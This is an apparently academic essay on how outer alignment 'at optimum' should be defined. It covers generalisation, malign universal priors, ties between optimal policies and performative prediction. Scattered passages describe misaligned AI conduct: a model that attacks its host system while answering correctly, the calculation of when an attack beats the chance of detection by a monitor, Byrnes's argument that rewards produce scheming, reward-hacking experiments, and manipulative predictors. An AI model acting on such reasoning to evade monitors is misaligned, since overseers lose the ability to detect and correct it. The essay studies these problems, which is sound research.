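Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth's choice would make almost every problem an outer one. Training environments never match deployment exactly, and most of the dangerous scenarios people worry about involve an AI gaining access to something that it lacked in training. Wentworth answered that a training procedure doesn't need identical environments, only robustness to the changes that matter, and that learning the causal structure of a task is one way to get it. But he accepted that one could divide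 his notion into two parts: whether the objective would give good policies a high score in deployment, and whether policies that do well in training also do well in deployment. He later added an update to the post, restating the core of his argument as

$$\text{outer alignment} + \text{no generalisation error} + \text{full optimisation} \implies \text{alignment}.$$

This is a large concession on terminology, since most of what he had been calling outer misalignment was generalisation error. But it does not affect his main conclusion that, once the objective and generalisation are dealt with, a model that contains its own optimiser is a further problem only if it exploits flaws in the training search.

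### One scan, two labels

Hubinger used the phrase "infinite data" to remove generalisation from the definition. Wentworth objected that unlimited data from one distribution would not reveal what is optimal on another. A commenter who had discussed the matter with Hubinger explained that the phrase covers training and deployment data together. Wentworth replied that this still leaves the proportions unspecified, and that a mixture with 25% training data could have a different optimal strategy from one with 98%.

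Hubinger thought this was a problem only for reinforcement learning, since in supervised learning a perfect model is right on every data point, however often each one occurs. Wentworth replied with the example of a medical scan that doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer. With enough data, the same image will appear repeatedly, sometimes from a patient with cancer and sometimes from one without.

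Suppose that one such image comes from a patient with cancer 30% of the time in training and 60% of the time in deployment, perhaps because the second hospital sees sicker people. Suppose also that the image is equally common in both places. If a share $w$ of the data comes from deployment, the chance of cancer given this image is

$$0.3(1-w) + 0.6w = 0.3 + 0.3w.$$

A model that must give one label makes the fewest errors by choosing the likelier one. The likelier label becomes "cancer" when $0.3 + 0.3w > 0.5$, that is, when deployment data make up more than two thirds of the mixture.

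| Training data | Deployment data | Chance of cancer | Label with the fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | 30.6% | No cancer |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 50% | Either |
| 25% | 75% | 52.5% | Cancer |
| 0% | 100% | 60% | Cancer |

Wentworth's two mixtures fall on opposite sides of the line. He pointed out that even with infinitely many examples from both sources, the deployment share could shrink towards zero, and the optimum would then be whatever is optimal in training. Specifying infinite data from both sources therefore doesn't determine which policy is optimal.

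The loss also affects how much the mixture matters. If the model outputs a probability and the loss is $-\log p$, the optimal output is the chance of cancer in the mixture, so every mixture has a different optimum. If the loss for a missed cancer is 99 times the loss for a false alarm, like the missed cases of pneumonia in the chest X-ray experiment, the label "cancer" has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of cancer is above 1%. That is true in all the mixtures, so they have the same optimum.

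Hubinger's reply holds if identical inputs always have the same correct label and the set of allowed models includes the function that gives those labels. If all functions are allowed, as in the January formula, the reply requires only that the chance of cancer given an image be the same in training and deployment. One hospital may see some images far more often than the other, because the best answer to each image doesn't depend on how common it is. In the scan example, however, the chance of cancer given an image differs between the two hospitals.

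Real learners also violate the condition on allowed models. Wentworth noted that a learner's inductive biases can lead it to treat different images alike, which creates the same difficulty. If a network can't distinguish an image that always means cancer from one that never does, its best answer depends on which is more common, even though neither label is uncertain.

The requirement of optimal loss on every data point, taken literally, can also be impossible to meet. If a healthy patient and a sick one produce identical images, no function from images to labels can label both correctly. No model is then optimal, so the loss satisfies the definition vacuously, as the unlimited paperclip count does. To avoid this, "optimal on a data point" has to mean the lowest expected loss given the input, and an expected loss requires a distribution.

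The simplest repair is to require the policy to be optimal on deployment data alone. Wentworth suggested this wording as closer to what Hubinger meant, and Hubinger had already said that in reinforcement learning the model should be optimal for the deployment MDP. Under this definition, the best label for the scan is "cancer". The definition determines the optimum as long as the deployment distribution doesn't depend on the model, but it does depend on the model when predictions change the outcomes they predict.

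Wentworth still objected. He wanted a definition that separates generalisation problems from other problems wherever they occur, and he thought Hubinger's worked only where they had never arisen. Hubinger replied that eliminating them was the purpose. That seems a fair aim for a definition meant to judge an objective in isolation, but the scan example shows that the optimum also depends on how often each label goes with each image, which someone still has to specify.

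### Memorising the answers

During this argument Hubinger published *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020), the source of the November definitions. Its footnote refers to the data points that a model "ever encounters". Ngo assumed that this should mean all the data points the model *could* ever encounter. Otherwise, he wrote, memorisation is enough, because any model encounters only finitely many.

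Hubinger declined the change. Optimal loss on everything the model could encounter was a stronger condition than he needed, and harder to define because it relies on a counterfactual. He required only that the model give the best answer to every input it ever actually receives.

This does exclude ordinary memorisation, in which a network stores the training answers and fails on new questions. To be optimal, a lookup table would also have to contain the answer to every question that users will ask later. No training procedure could produce such a table except by extraordinary luck, but the definition covers every function, including this table.

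Suppose there are ten possible inputs and two possible answers to each, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible models. If the model only receives six of the inputs, $2^{4} = 16$ models answer all six correctly. Only one of those sixteen also answers the other four correctly.

Another reader thought Hubinger had not answered the objection. A table of answers always scores perfectly on finite data, but it doesn't intuitively seem intent aligned. If such a table is never intent aligned, every objective has a misaligned optimum, so no objective can be outer aligned.

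If we judge a model by its conduct, the table is arguably harmless, since it is right on every input it receives. But that standard doesn't fit the word "trying" in the January definition, because a table isn't obviously trying to do anything. Adopting Ngo's "could ever encounter" would remove the sixteen-way tie, but would require specifying which inputs are possible. For camera images or text, these might include every arrangement of pixels or letters, many of which have no correct answer.

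Hubinger's version has another odd consequence. If two companies trained on the same objective and deployed identical models, the objective could be outer aligned for one and not for the other, because only the second company's customers happened to ask a question on which the objective rewards a harmful answer. Nobody could confirm that an objective was outer aligned until deployment had ended.

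### A reward for lava

Requiring the policy to be optimal only on the training distribution would avoid this dependence on the future. A commenter on Wentworth's post, apparently Rohin Shah, argued against that with an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the paper's version, Alice designs a reward so that her robot will go to a pot of gold and prefer dirt paths on the way. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward omits it. The robot later meets lava and drives straight through it.

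In the commenter's version, the reward function gives +100 for lava, but no lava appears in training. If outer alignment requires only that the reward encourage good behaviour on the training distribution, this reward function is outer aligned. Hubinger had suggested a general version of inner alignment, in which the trained model should behave well according to the reward function. A robot that walks into lava whenever it can meets that condition, so it would be both outer and inner aligned even though the lava would destroy it.

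To compare this reading with the others, suppose the gold is worth 10 and each square of dirt −1, counting each square once. In deployment, the direct route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses seven squares of dirt.

| Reward for lava | Total by the direct route | Total by the detour | Optimal route in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −92 | 3 | Detour |
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Through the lava |
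| +100 | 108 | 3 | Through the lava |

Without lava in training, these three rewards have the same optimal policies there. If we also judge those policies only by what they do in training, all three rewards pass. Wentworth's version requires optimality in training but judges behaviour in deployment. All three rewards then fail, because a policy can be optimal on the training maps and do anything when it meets lava. To separate the reward Alice should have written from the other two, the definition must require optimality on the deployment distribution. This is a strong reason to prefer that distribution if the definition is supposed to assess objectives.

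However, *Outer vs inner misalignment* points out that a policy's misbehaviour in a test environment doesn't depend on how anyone evaluates the original reward there, because no further training takes place. It depends on the rewards the policy received in training and on how it generalised. Whether Alice wrote −100 or +100 for lava made no difference to the robot, which never received either number, so the reward function that the deployment reading identifies as better would not have produced a better robot.

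*Inverse Reward Design* treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Its central assumption is that a designer is more likely to choose a reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, judged by the true reward. Alice's choice is then consistent with many possible true rewards, including some under which lava is a disaster, so a cautious robot can avoid lava. On that view, it is a mistake to ask which policy is optimal for her reward on a map with lava, because she never meant the reward to apply there.

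The commenter also disliked that the "limit of infinite data" seemed to require anyone defending an objective to argue about all possible situations. He preferred to leave that task to inner alignment and treat outer alignment as a property of behaviour that people can check.

### Which prior predicts best?

For systems that predict, the disagreement over data affected how whole proposals for building safe AI were judged. Hubinger's 2020 overview of 11 such proposals classed two that rely on prediction as probably not outer aligned. He thought optimal prediction requires something like Bayesian inference from a universal prior. Such a prior includes every computer program that could generate the data and gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of about $2^{-n}$. The predictor discards programs that conflict with the data so far, or reduces their weight, and forecasts with the rest. This procedure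 is called Solomonoff induction.

Some short programs might describe whole inhabited universes. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu argues that the simplest way to predict a human might be to run a simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If those inhabitants wanted people here to act in certain ways, they would have an incentive to alter the simulation and so change the predictions. A predictor that gave such programs enough weight would be partly under the inhabitants' control.

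In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Lukas Finnveden disputed Hubinger's classification. Hubinger had classed a proposal based on imitation as probably outer aligned. But imitating a human amounts to predicting what the human will do and then doing it, so if prediction is misaligned, imitation is too. Finnveden's main point was that there are many universal priors, one for each choice of programming language, and they make different predictions. If a model must have optimal loss on all data it ever encounters, the only prior that matters is the one that does best on those data. Altering predictions to gain power makes them less accurate, so a prior that allowed it would not be the best.

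Suppose an honest program is 10 bits longer than a manipulative one, so the prior favours the manipulative program by 1,024 to 1. Both predict the first 10,000 observations perfectly, so the ratio doesn't change. On the next observation the manipulative program lies, giving the true outcome a probability of 0.001, while the honest one gives it 1. The ratio falls to about 1.02 to 1. A second such lie puts the honest program ahead by nearly 1,000 to 1. The predictor's long-run accuracy barely falls, but it may have given bad advice at the one moment that mattered, which a model with optimal loss on every observation would never do.

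Finnveden therefore classed malign priors as an inner alignment problem. A manipulative program can do well on the training and validation data and make false predictions only in deployment, much like a deceptive model, so it is hard to tell whether one has the optimal predictor. Another commenter reached the same conclusion by arguing that Solomonoff induction is a way of learning, whereas the definition concerns the loss at the optimum, and that with infinite data the malign programs lose their influence whatever the programming language.

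A commenter also questioned whether "prediction" specifies an objective. Designers who have chosen a loss, such as squared error, still need a prior to define the expected loss they want to minimise. The commenter said that it makes sense to ask whether prediction with a particular prior is outer aligned, and that prediction with the Solomonoff prior may not be.

The two positions are compatible because they use different optima. The first is the best forecast in hindsight, which requires no prior. If a coin lands heads, that forecast was a probability of 1 for heads, and a model that always gave 1 to whatever happened would have a loss of zero. The second is the best forecast in advance, which for a fair coin is 0.5, a number that comes from a prior or an assumed distribution. Finnveden's argument works for the hindsight optimum, where the right answers leave nothing to manipulate. He thought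 the choice between the two made little difference, but if the forecaster's uncertainty comes from a universal prior, using the second optimum reopens the question he was trying to settle.

### Text that nobody has written

Finnveden admitted that his short argument passed over a difficulty: the data depend on where the correct answers come from. He distinguished four cases.

| Source of the correct answer | Example | Optimal performance |
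|---|---|---|
| A program checks it | Winning at chess | Unambiguous |
| The world reveals it | Predicting what a camera will record | Predicting what the camera goes on to record |
| A person supplies it | Labelling photographs | Giving the answer, or the spread of answers, that the labeller would have given |
| Nobody supplies it | Learning from a large collection of internet text | Requires a distribution over text that doesn't exist yet |

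When people label photographs, we can imagine changing the picture while holding the labeller and the rest of the world fixed. This doesn't work for a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained on existing text. If a prompt begins "Hi I'm Lukas and", the prediction has to depend on what sort of person is likely to be writing and in what sort of world. Holding the writer fixed would mean predicting how a random person would continue after finding that they had just typed those words. In the notation of causal inference, the labelling task requires $p(y \mid do(x))$, the distribution of answers after someone sets the input to $x$, while language modelling requires $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution given that $x$ occurred.

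The internet contains only a tiny part of the text that users might enter, so Finnveden looked for ways to extend this data. He rejected conditioning a universal prior on the training text because the prior may be malign, in which case almost nothing would be outer aligned. He also considered asking how humans would continue the text if they became extremely good at predicting it, but he wanted a definition that still applied to systems far beyond human performance.

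Finnveden's remaining option uses quantum randomness. He starts from a moment in the past, such as the beginning of the internet, and considers every future that could have followed, weighted by quantum probabilities. He keeps only the futures in which, by 2020, someone had trained a model with GPT-3's architecture on exactly GPT-3's training data. In most of these futures, the researchers also held back some text for testing. A model is optimal if it predicts the pooled test text from all of them as well as possible. Finnveden thought this mostly well defined, though he was wary of how contrived it was.

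The commenter who asked for a prior was less satisfied. The quantum version would require a theory of quantum gravity. Both it and the universal prior would probably be accurate enough to bring back self-fulfilling predictions. Only the human version looked feasible, because humans could notice the problem and refuse to take part. It is a little alarming that the definition needs any of this machinery for ordinary next-word prediction, one of the most common objectives in AI.

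The choice of prior can permanently affect how an agent acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior. For prediction, changing the programming language that defines the prior alters the standard error bounds only by a constant. Leike and Hutter knew of no such result for AIXI, and they constructed priors under which it misbehaves drastically. One of these, the dogmatic prior, makes the agent nearly certain that any departure from a given policy leads to zero reward for ever. The agent then follows that policy as long as the policy's expected reward doesn't fall too low.

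Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.1 per step in a room and would get 1 per step outside. Its prior gives a 99.9% probability that the reward outside is zero forever, and 0.1% that it is 1 per step. The expected reward for leaving is 0.001 per step, so the agent stays. What it observes in the room fits both hypotheses equally well, so it never learns that its prior is wrong. A predictor with an equally bad prior would soon correct itself, because it sees the outcome whatever it forecasts.

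Leike and Hutter also considered a standard that doesn't depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. They proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the set of environments includes all computable ones, so the standard rules out no policy. Hubinger's deployment MDP does give a definite answer for the agent in the room, which is to leave. But that answer depends on a fact about the outside that the agent doesn't know and its builders may not know either.

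## Which optimal policies count, and what would make one aligned?

Even with the data fixed, a loss may have many optimal policies, and the definition requires all of them to be aligned. A constant loss gives every model a score of 5 whatever it does, so every model is optimal, including policy D, which wrecks the factory's heating to make clips that nobody ordered. The constant loss therefore fails, as it should, because a developer who trained on it would have no reason to expect one model rather than another. It would pass a weaker definition that required only at least one optimal policy to be aligned. A loss with exactly one optimal policy passes exactly when that policy is aligned.

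Most losses fall between these extremes because they are constant over some part of what a model does. Suppose the builders of the railway-crossing controller set a loss of 1 whenever the barrier is up as a train passes, and 0 otherwise. A controller that lowers the barrier for each train and raises it afterwards has a loss of 0, but so does one that never raises it, which would hold up an ambulance when no train is coming. In any situation where the loss is the same whatever the model does, every behaviour is optimal. If each such situation offers one harmless and one harmful action, only one of the tied policies is harmless in all of them.

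*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a less artificial case. An agent that learns from labels that are always correct might learn to predict either the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. The paper points out that both policies are optimal in training but differ on code designed to mislead. If nobody can supply the correct label for such code once the agent is in use, no score will ever distinguish the two policies.

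Such ties are normal when training covers only part of the input space. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) studies models that learn from automatically checked answers about text and images. It proves that if the training inputs are finitely many points in a continuous space, infinitely many rules agree with the correct one on all of them but still have a positive probability of being wrong elsewhere.

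*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows how far unscored behaviour can deteriorate. The researchers started with a model that mixed 20 policies, one of which answered only question types A, D and F. They then rewarded correct answers on those three types, using 4,800 prompts. Accuracy on A, D and F rose to roughly 60%, while accuracy on types B, C and E fell to 0, although all six types required the same capabilities. But the mixture contained no policy that answered all six types, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would favour such a policy over one that answered only A, D and F if both scored equally well.

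### Same answers, different programs

A commenter on the January 2020 post argued that ties between optimal models defeat the definition. For any model $M$ that is optimal on some loss, one can build a second model, $M'$, that first hacks its computer's operating system, or mistreats simulated minds, and then gives exactly the same answers as $M$. A loss that scores only the answers gives both models the same score, so $M'$ is also optimal. Therefore no loss that scores only answers can count as outer aligned, unless it has no optimal model.

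The example also exposes a mismatch in the January formula, which treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs but requires us to say whether that function is trying to do what we want. $M$ and $M'$ compute the same function, yet one program is harmless and the other attacks the computer it runs on.

Hubinger's answer, in *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*, was to include every input and output channel when treating a model as a function. The attack is then part of the output, so $M$ and $M'$ are different functions. A loss can therefore assign them different values, but a given loss may not. The full output can be written as a pair $(y, z)$, where $y$ is the answer and $z$ is every other effect on the world. If the loss depends only on $y$, outputs that differ only in $z$ have the same loss. For example, if the crossing controller can attack the signalling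 network by day, at night, both or neither, then four controllers that position the barrier perfectly tie for the lowest loss, and only one of them never attacks.

The usual losses ignore $z$. The loss for predicting text depends on the probability that the model gave to the next word, and not on how much power the computer drew or what else it sent over the network. A developer could add a monitor and a penalty. Suppose an attack gains the model $g$ points, the monitor detects it with probability $p$, and detection costs $P$ points. The attack raises the expected score when

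$$g > pP.$$

In the commenter's example the attack gains nothing, so $g = 0$ and any positive chance of detection breaks the tie in favour of $M$. But if the attack gains half a point, the penalty is 10 and a careful attacker has a 1% chance of being caught, then the expected penalty is only 0.1 and the optimal policy attacks. A penalty above 50 would deter this attacker, but no penalty is large enough if the monitor can never detect the attack.

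Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that almost every reward function in the literature has this weakness, because it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. A negative reward for lying and stealing is therefore, in effect, a negative reward for getting caught. Byrnes is mainly concerned with what training would produce in AI systems that learn as the brain does, and that part of the argument is speculative. But the claim about the optimal policy requires only that some profitable misconduct goes undetected. Rewards that also depend on the model's internal workings might help, although Byrnes told a reader that the pessimistic argument applies to at least some of them. A loss would have to depend on the internal computation to penalise the mistreatment of simulated minds, since that harm need not affect anything outside the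 computer.

Finnveden, who defended prediction as outer aligned, preferred to leave side channels out of the definition. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this amounts to assuming a model in which the dangerous actions don't exist. A system whose goal was to kill as many people as possible would then pass if its only permitted channel was harmless, and Shah thought calling such a system "aligned" missed the point. The objection is strongest for narrow systems such as image classifiers. A language model can do harm through its ordinary text, so excluding side channels still leaves open what an optimal one would write.

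### Comparing fewer models

The obvious alternative to Hubinger's class of all functions is to compare only the networks that developers could build. This removes the problem that an optimal policy might not exist. A network with a fixed number of parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has finitely many possible settings, so if each setting has a definite loss, at least one has the lowest. This holds even for a classifier that can never output a probability of exactly 1.

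It also blocks the crude form of the same-answers objection. A standard network multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed pattern, and no choice of parameters makes it issue a command to the operating system before it starts, so $M'$ isn't in the class unless the arithmetic itself can disturb the hardware. If the developers connect the network to tools that can run commands, the attack goes through the network's ordinary outputs, where a loss can at least record it.

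The cost is that the verdict now depends on the class. The factory owner's three losses show how:

| Policies compared | Minus clips | Distance from order | Distance plus pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | D is optimal: fails | A and B are optimal: fails | A is optimal: passes |
| A and C (the machine can't reach the pipes) | C is optimal: fails | A is optimal: passes | A is optimal: passes |
| B, C and D (the network can't represent A) | D is optimal: fails | B is optimal: fails | B is optimal: fails |

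If a smaller policy class keeps at least one of the old optimal policies, the restriction can only remove optimal policies, which makes the test easier to pass. For example, the loss that measures distance from the order passes once policy B is impossible. But if the smaller class contains none of the old optimal policies, the best remaining policy may be one that nobody had to consider before. The third loss ranks A above B, as the owner would want, and fails in the last row only because the network can't implement A.

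A developer who adopts this version has to retest a loss for every new architecture, which Hubinger wanted to avoid. Restricting the class further, to networks that training would find, makes the definition depend on the optimiser and the starting point as well. Developers would then be back to judging a loss together with its training method.

Another way to break ties is to add a regularisation term, a penalty on some property of the model other than its answers, such as its size. The commenter who raised the same-answers objection later added that it may fail against such a loss. Let the total loss be

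$$L(M) + \lambda\, C(M),$$

where $C$ measures complexity and $\lambda$ is a positive weight. Suppose $M$ makes no errors and has complexity 100, and $M'$ has complexity 110 because of the extra code for the attack. $M$ then has the lower total for any positive $\lambda$. Note that $C$ has to apply to programs here, not to functions, or it couldn't tell the two apart.

The weight $\lambda$ needs to be chosen carefully, because a crude model with an error loss of 1 and complexity 40 beats $M$ when $100\lambda > 1 + 40\lambda$, that is, when $\lambda$ is above 1/60. A more serious problem is that complexity is a poor guide to harm. The crossing controller that never raises its barrier, for example, is about as simple as a controller can be. If a rule that is wrong on unscored inputs is simpler than the correct rule, the same penalty selects the wrong rule, as *Improving Generalization Robustness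 of Multimodal RLVR* also proves.

Byrnes argues that a preference for simplicity may not lead an agent to learn "follow the rules" rather than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", even if the first is simpler. The preference breaks ties only in the absence of other evidence, and an agent that has profited from undetected rule-breaking has evidence for the exception. He adds that game-playing systems already learn such exceptions, for example avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. So regularisation removes the particular $M'$ in the objection, because that model does extra work for no gain, but it gives no general assurance about the models that remain.

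### What "trying" lets through

The definition also needs a standard for judging whether each optimal model is aligned. Hubinger requires only that the model be trying to do what we want. A commenter asked why "trying" was necessary, since an optimal model would surely do what we want and never make even an honest mistake. Hubinger answered with the example of HCH, an idealised tree of humans, each of whom can ask questions of further copies of the tree. HCH is the intended optimum of a training method that imitates a human who can consult the model. The humans in the tree would sometimes make mistakes, and Hubinger wanted to call HCH aligned anyway.

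A model can perform optimally on a loss without doing what people want, so a definition of outer alignment must also say what "aligned" means. The first attempt to do this failed. An early version of the November 2020 post called an agent intent aligned if its behavioural objective was "aligned with humans". A reader asked what that meant for an objective, and gave the example of a robot that wants to win at chess. A weak robot just looks for good moves, but a stronger one might drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger then changed the definition to say that an agent is intent aligned if its behavioural objective is outer aligned. But an objective was still defined as outer aligned if all its optimal models are intent aligned, so each term was defined by the other.

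Another reader noticed that the definitions of intent alignment and outer alignment are circular. Suppose a model makes as many paperclips as possible, and its behavioural objective is the number of paperclips. The model is intent aligned if the paperclip objective is outer aligned, and that objective is outer aligned if models like this one are intent aligned. The definitions are consistent with both being aligned and with neither being aligned, so they don't determine which is true.

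Under the repaired version, a model is intent aligned if people would find nothing bad in the optimal policy for its behavioural objective, the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from its behaviour. The chess robot now fails this definition even while it is weak, because the optimal policy for winning at chess includes drugging the tea. The optimal policy is meant to represent what the agent would do if it never made mistakes, according to a footnote.

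This breaks the circle because it refers to people's judgement of actions, not to outer alignment. But inferring a model's objective requires separating its goals from its mistakes. A later reviewer of the post called this "thorny territory", because it is far from clear what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would be.

### Wants and mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) give reasons to doubt that behaviour is enough to determine a person's preferences. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer who knows the whole policy $\pi$ wants to find the pair that produced it, so that $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function fits when paired with a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the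 reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Their paper is about humans, but the argument carries over directly to a trained model. Suppose an engineer watches a factory controller follow policy B, which fills the order by melting the heating pipes. Each of these explanations fits:

| Assumed planner | Recovered objective | Optimal policy for that objective | Is the controller intent aligned? |
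|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | One point for each action the controller in fact takes | B | No |
| Mistakes the pipes for scrap metal | What the owner wants | A | Yes |
| Does the same thing whatever the objective | Zero for everything | All four | Only if some harmless optimum is enough |
| Mistakes the pipes for scrap metal and reverses every preference | The opposite of what the owner wants | D | No |

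The zero objective in the third row is the constant loss again, so the choice between "some" and "all" also arises in the definition of "aligned".

More data wouldn't help. Hubinger's footnote imagines perfect inverse reinforcement learning with infinite data, but Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy completely. A natural suggestion is to choose the simplest pair. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the pair, and show that in any reasonable programming language the pairs in the first and third rows are close to the simplest possible, because each takes only a few lines to construct from the policy itself. Simplicity also can't reject the fourth row in favour of the second. If $-p$ is the planner that negates the reward before applying $p$, then

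$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

and two minus signs add almost nothing to a program.

One part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is weaker than the rest. To show that simplicity picks the wrong explanation of human behaviour, and doesn't merely fail to pick the right one, they need the sensible explanation to be substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, citing the intricacy of human biases and how much people disagree about what is rational. A critic objected that the sensible explanation might be complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. The critic added that their reasoning would also show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics, because one can always propose an empty universe whose only law is a list of everything that happens. This seems a fair reply to the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the fourth row.

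This matters for outer alignment because whether HCH is intent aligned can depend on how we describe its behavioural objective. Suppose HCH gives a dangerous answer by honest mistake. If its objective is to answer exactly as HCH does, the optimal policy repeats the mistake and HCH isn't intent aligned. If its objective is to help the person asking, the optimal policy corrects the mistake and HCH may be intent aligned. HCH's answers fit both descriptions, but Hubinger's verdict depends on the second.

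Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions, which state in advance what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely. Assuming a particular planner narrows the problem, but some ambiguity typically remains even when the assumption is correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much remains under each of the commonly used planners, and how far real behaviour may depart from the assumed planner before the inferences go wrong.

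Developers can examine a trained network's internals as well as its behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained on human ratings, and recovered rewards that captured the training objective but were not uniquely determined. *IR³* (2026) recovers a reward in this way and also examines the network's internals to find the features behind reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task.

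Another approach is to change a model's beliefs and see how its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note that an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a level may just learn to run right. They tested whether language models were pursuing a high score by changing the models' beliefs about what their grader wanted. Apollo Research, which carried out the work with OpenAI, reports that the average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86% in a model deliberately trained to hack rewards and 33% in the unmodified model. This is useful evidence about one specific motive, but the test assumes that a model pursuing a high score will act on its beliefs about the grader. Armstrong and Mindermann say observers must supply this kind of assumption about the planner.

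### Cats labelled as dogs

For many systems, it is unclear what doing "what we want" would mean. A reader asked Hubinger what "trying to do what we want" could mean for a predictor in general, and he replied that he wasn't sure what the question was. Shah raised a more specific version of the problem with Finnveden, who had said that an image classifier trained to predict the true label is outer aligned at optimum. Shah asked whether the loss would still be outer aligned if it swapped the labels, so that the optimal classifier called every cat a dog and every dog a cat. He also asked about a loss that rewards labelling humans as gorillas.

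Shah thought every answer was awkward. If both losses are outer aligned, the concept seems empty. If neither is, then even the original loss isn't outer aligned, because its categories could surely be improved too. And if only one is, Shah had no idea what the term meant. Finnveden replied that he would call a bad classifier aligned but less useful than a good one, though he was sympathetic to the view that alignment doesn't apply to classifiers at all. He had been asking whether the loss gives a system any incentive to take over the world, and swapping two labels doesn't create such an incentive.

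Shah's second answer seems easier to defend than he allowed. A loss can fail for rewarding the opposite of what the owner asked for without every loss with imperfect categories failing too. Someone who wants to tell cats from dogs can do so with the original loss but not with the one whose labels are swapped, even if a finer list of breeds would be better. But this verdict relies on knowing what the owner asked for. If the owner uses the swapped classifier in a cat flap that must keep dogs out, it admits every dog, and people would judge its actions bad. But if the owner knows about the swap and reverses the labels afterwards, the same classifier with the same loss works perfectly.

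## What if the model can change the data or the reward it is scored on?

A cat that a classifier wrongly shuts out may try the flap again, so the classifier's mistakes affect which pictures it sees next. A fixed distribution of situations is therefore an idealisation for any model whose outputs affect the world. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a model causes in its own inputs. Such changes can be welcome. If a collision alarm makes drivers brake in time, its warning turns out false, which is what its makers wanted.

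For a model like this, "optimal" can mean giving the right answer to each question as it comes, whatever that does to later questions. It can also mean having the lowest total loss over the model's whole history, including any reduction from changing the questions or their answers. The two definitions would be equivalent if the model's outputs didn't affect later questions or their answers.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

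Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast $p$ that a certain bank will suffer a run, and depositors read it. The more likely the forecast makes a run seem, the more of them withdraw their money, so that a run happens with probability $q = 0.1 + 0.8p$. The loss is the squared error, which is $(1-p)^2$ if there is a run and $p^2$ if there isn't. Its expected value is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = 0.1 + 0.6p - 0.6p^2.$$

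| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the forecast of 0.5 matches the chance of a run that it brings about, but it has the highest expected loss. Forecasts of 0 and 1 tie for the lowest, though each is wrong by ten percentage points. The expected loss is the sum of two parts, $(p-q)^2$ for inaccuracy and $q(1-q)$ for the unpredictability of the event. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the first part, but this one can also reduce the second by making a run very unlikely or very likely.

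If "optimal" means the lowest total loss, squared error is not outer aligned here, because one of the two optimal forecasts makes a run 90% likely. If it means the correct probability, the only optimal forecast is 0.5. That forecast is accurate but makes a run 50% likely, compared with 10% for the inaccurate forecast of 0. Depositors might well prefer the inaccurate forecast, or no forecast at all.

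### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general theory. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. One of their examples is a bank that judges a borrower risky, charges a high interest rate, and so makes a default more likely. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. A model is performatively optimal if its parameters minimise

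$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

where $\theta$ appears twice, because changing the model changes both its answers and the data. A model with parameters $\theta'$ is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that $\theta'$ produces:

$$\theta' \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta')}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

In the bank example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

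Developers often respond to shifting data by retraining on the latest batch. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and the data is not too sensitive to changes in the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. Suppose the newspaper starts with a forecast of 0.1 and replaces it each month with the frequency of runs that the last forecast produced. The forecasts go 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on towards 0.5, and the expected loss rises from 0.154 towards 0.25. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives another example, in which methods for finding stable points end at the worst point instead of the best.

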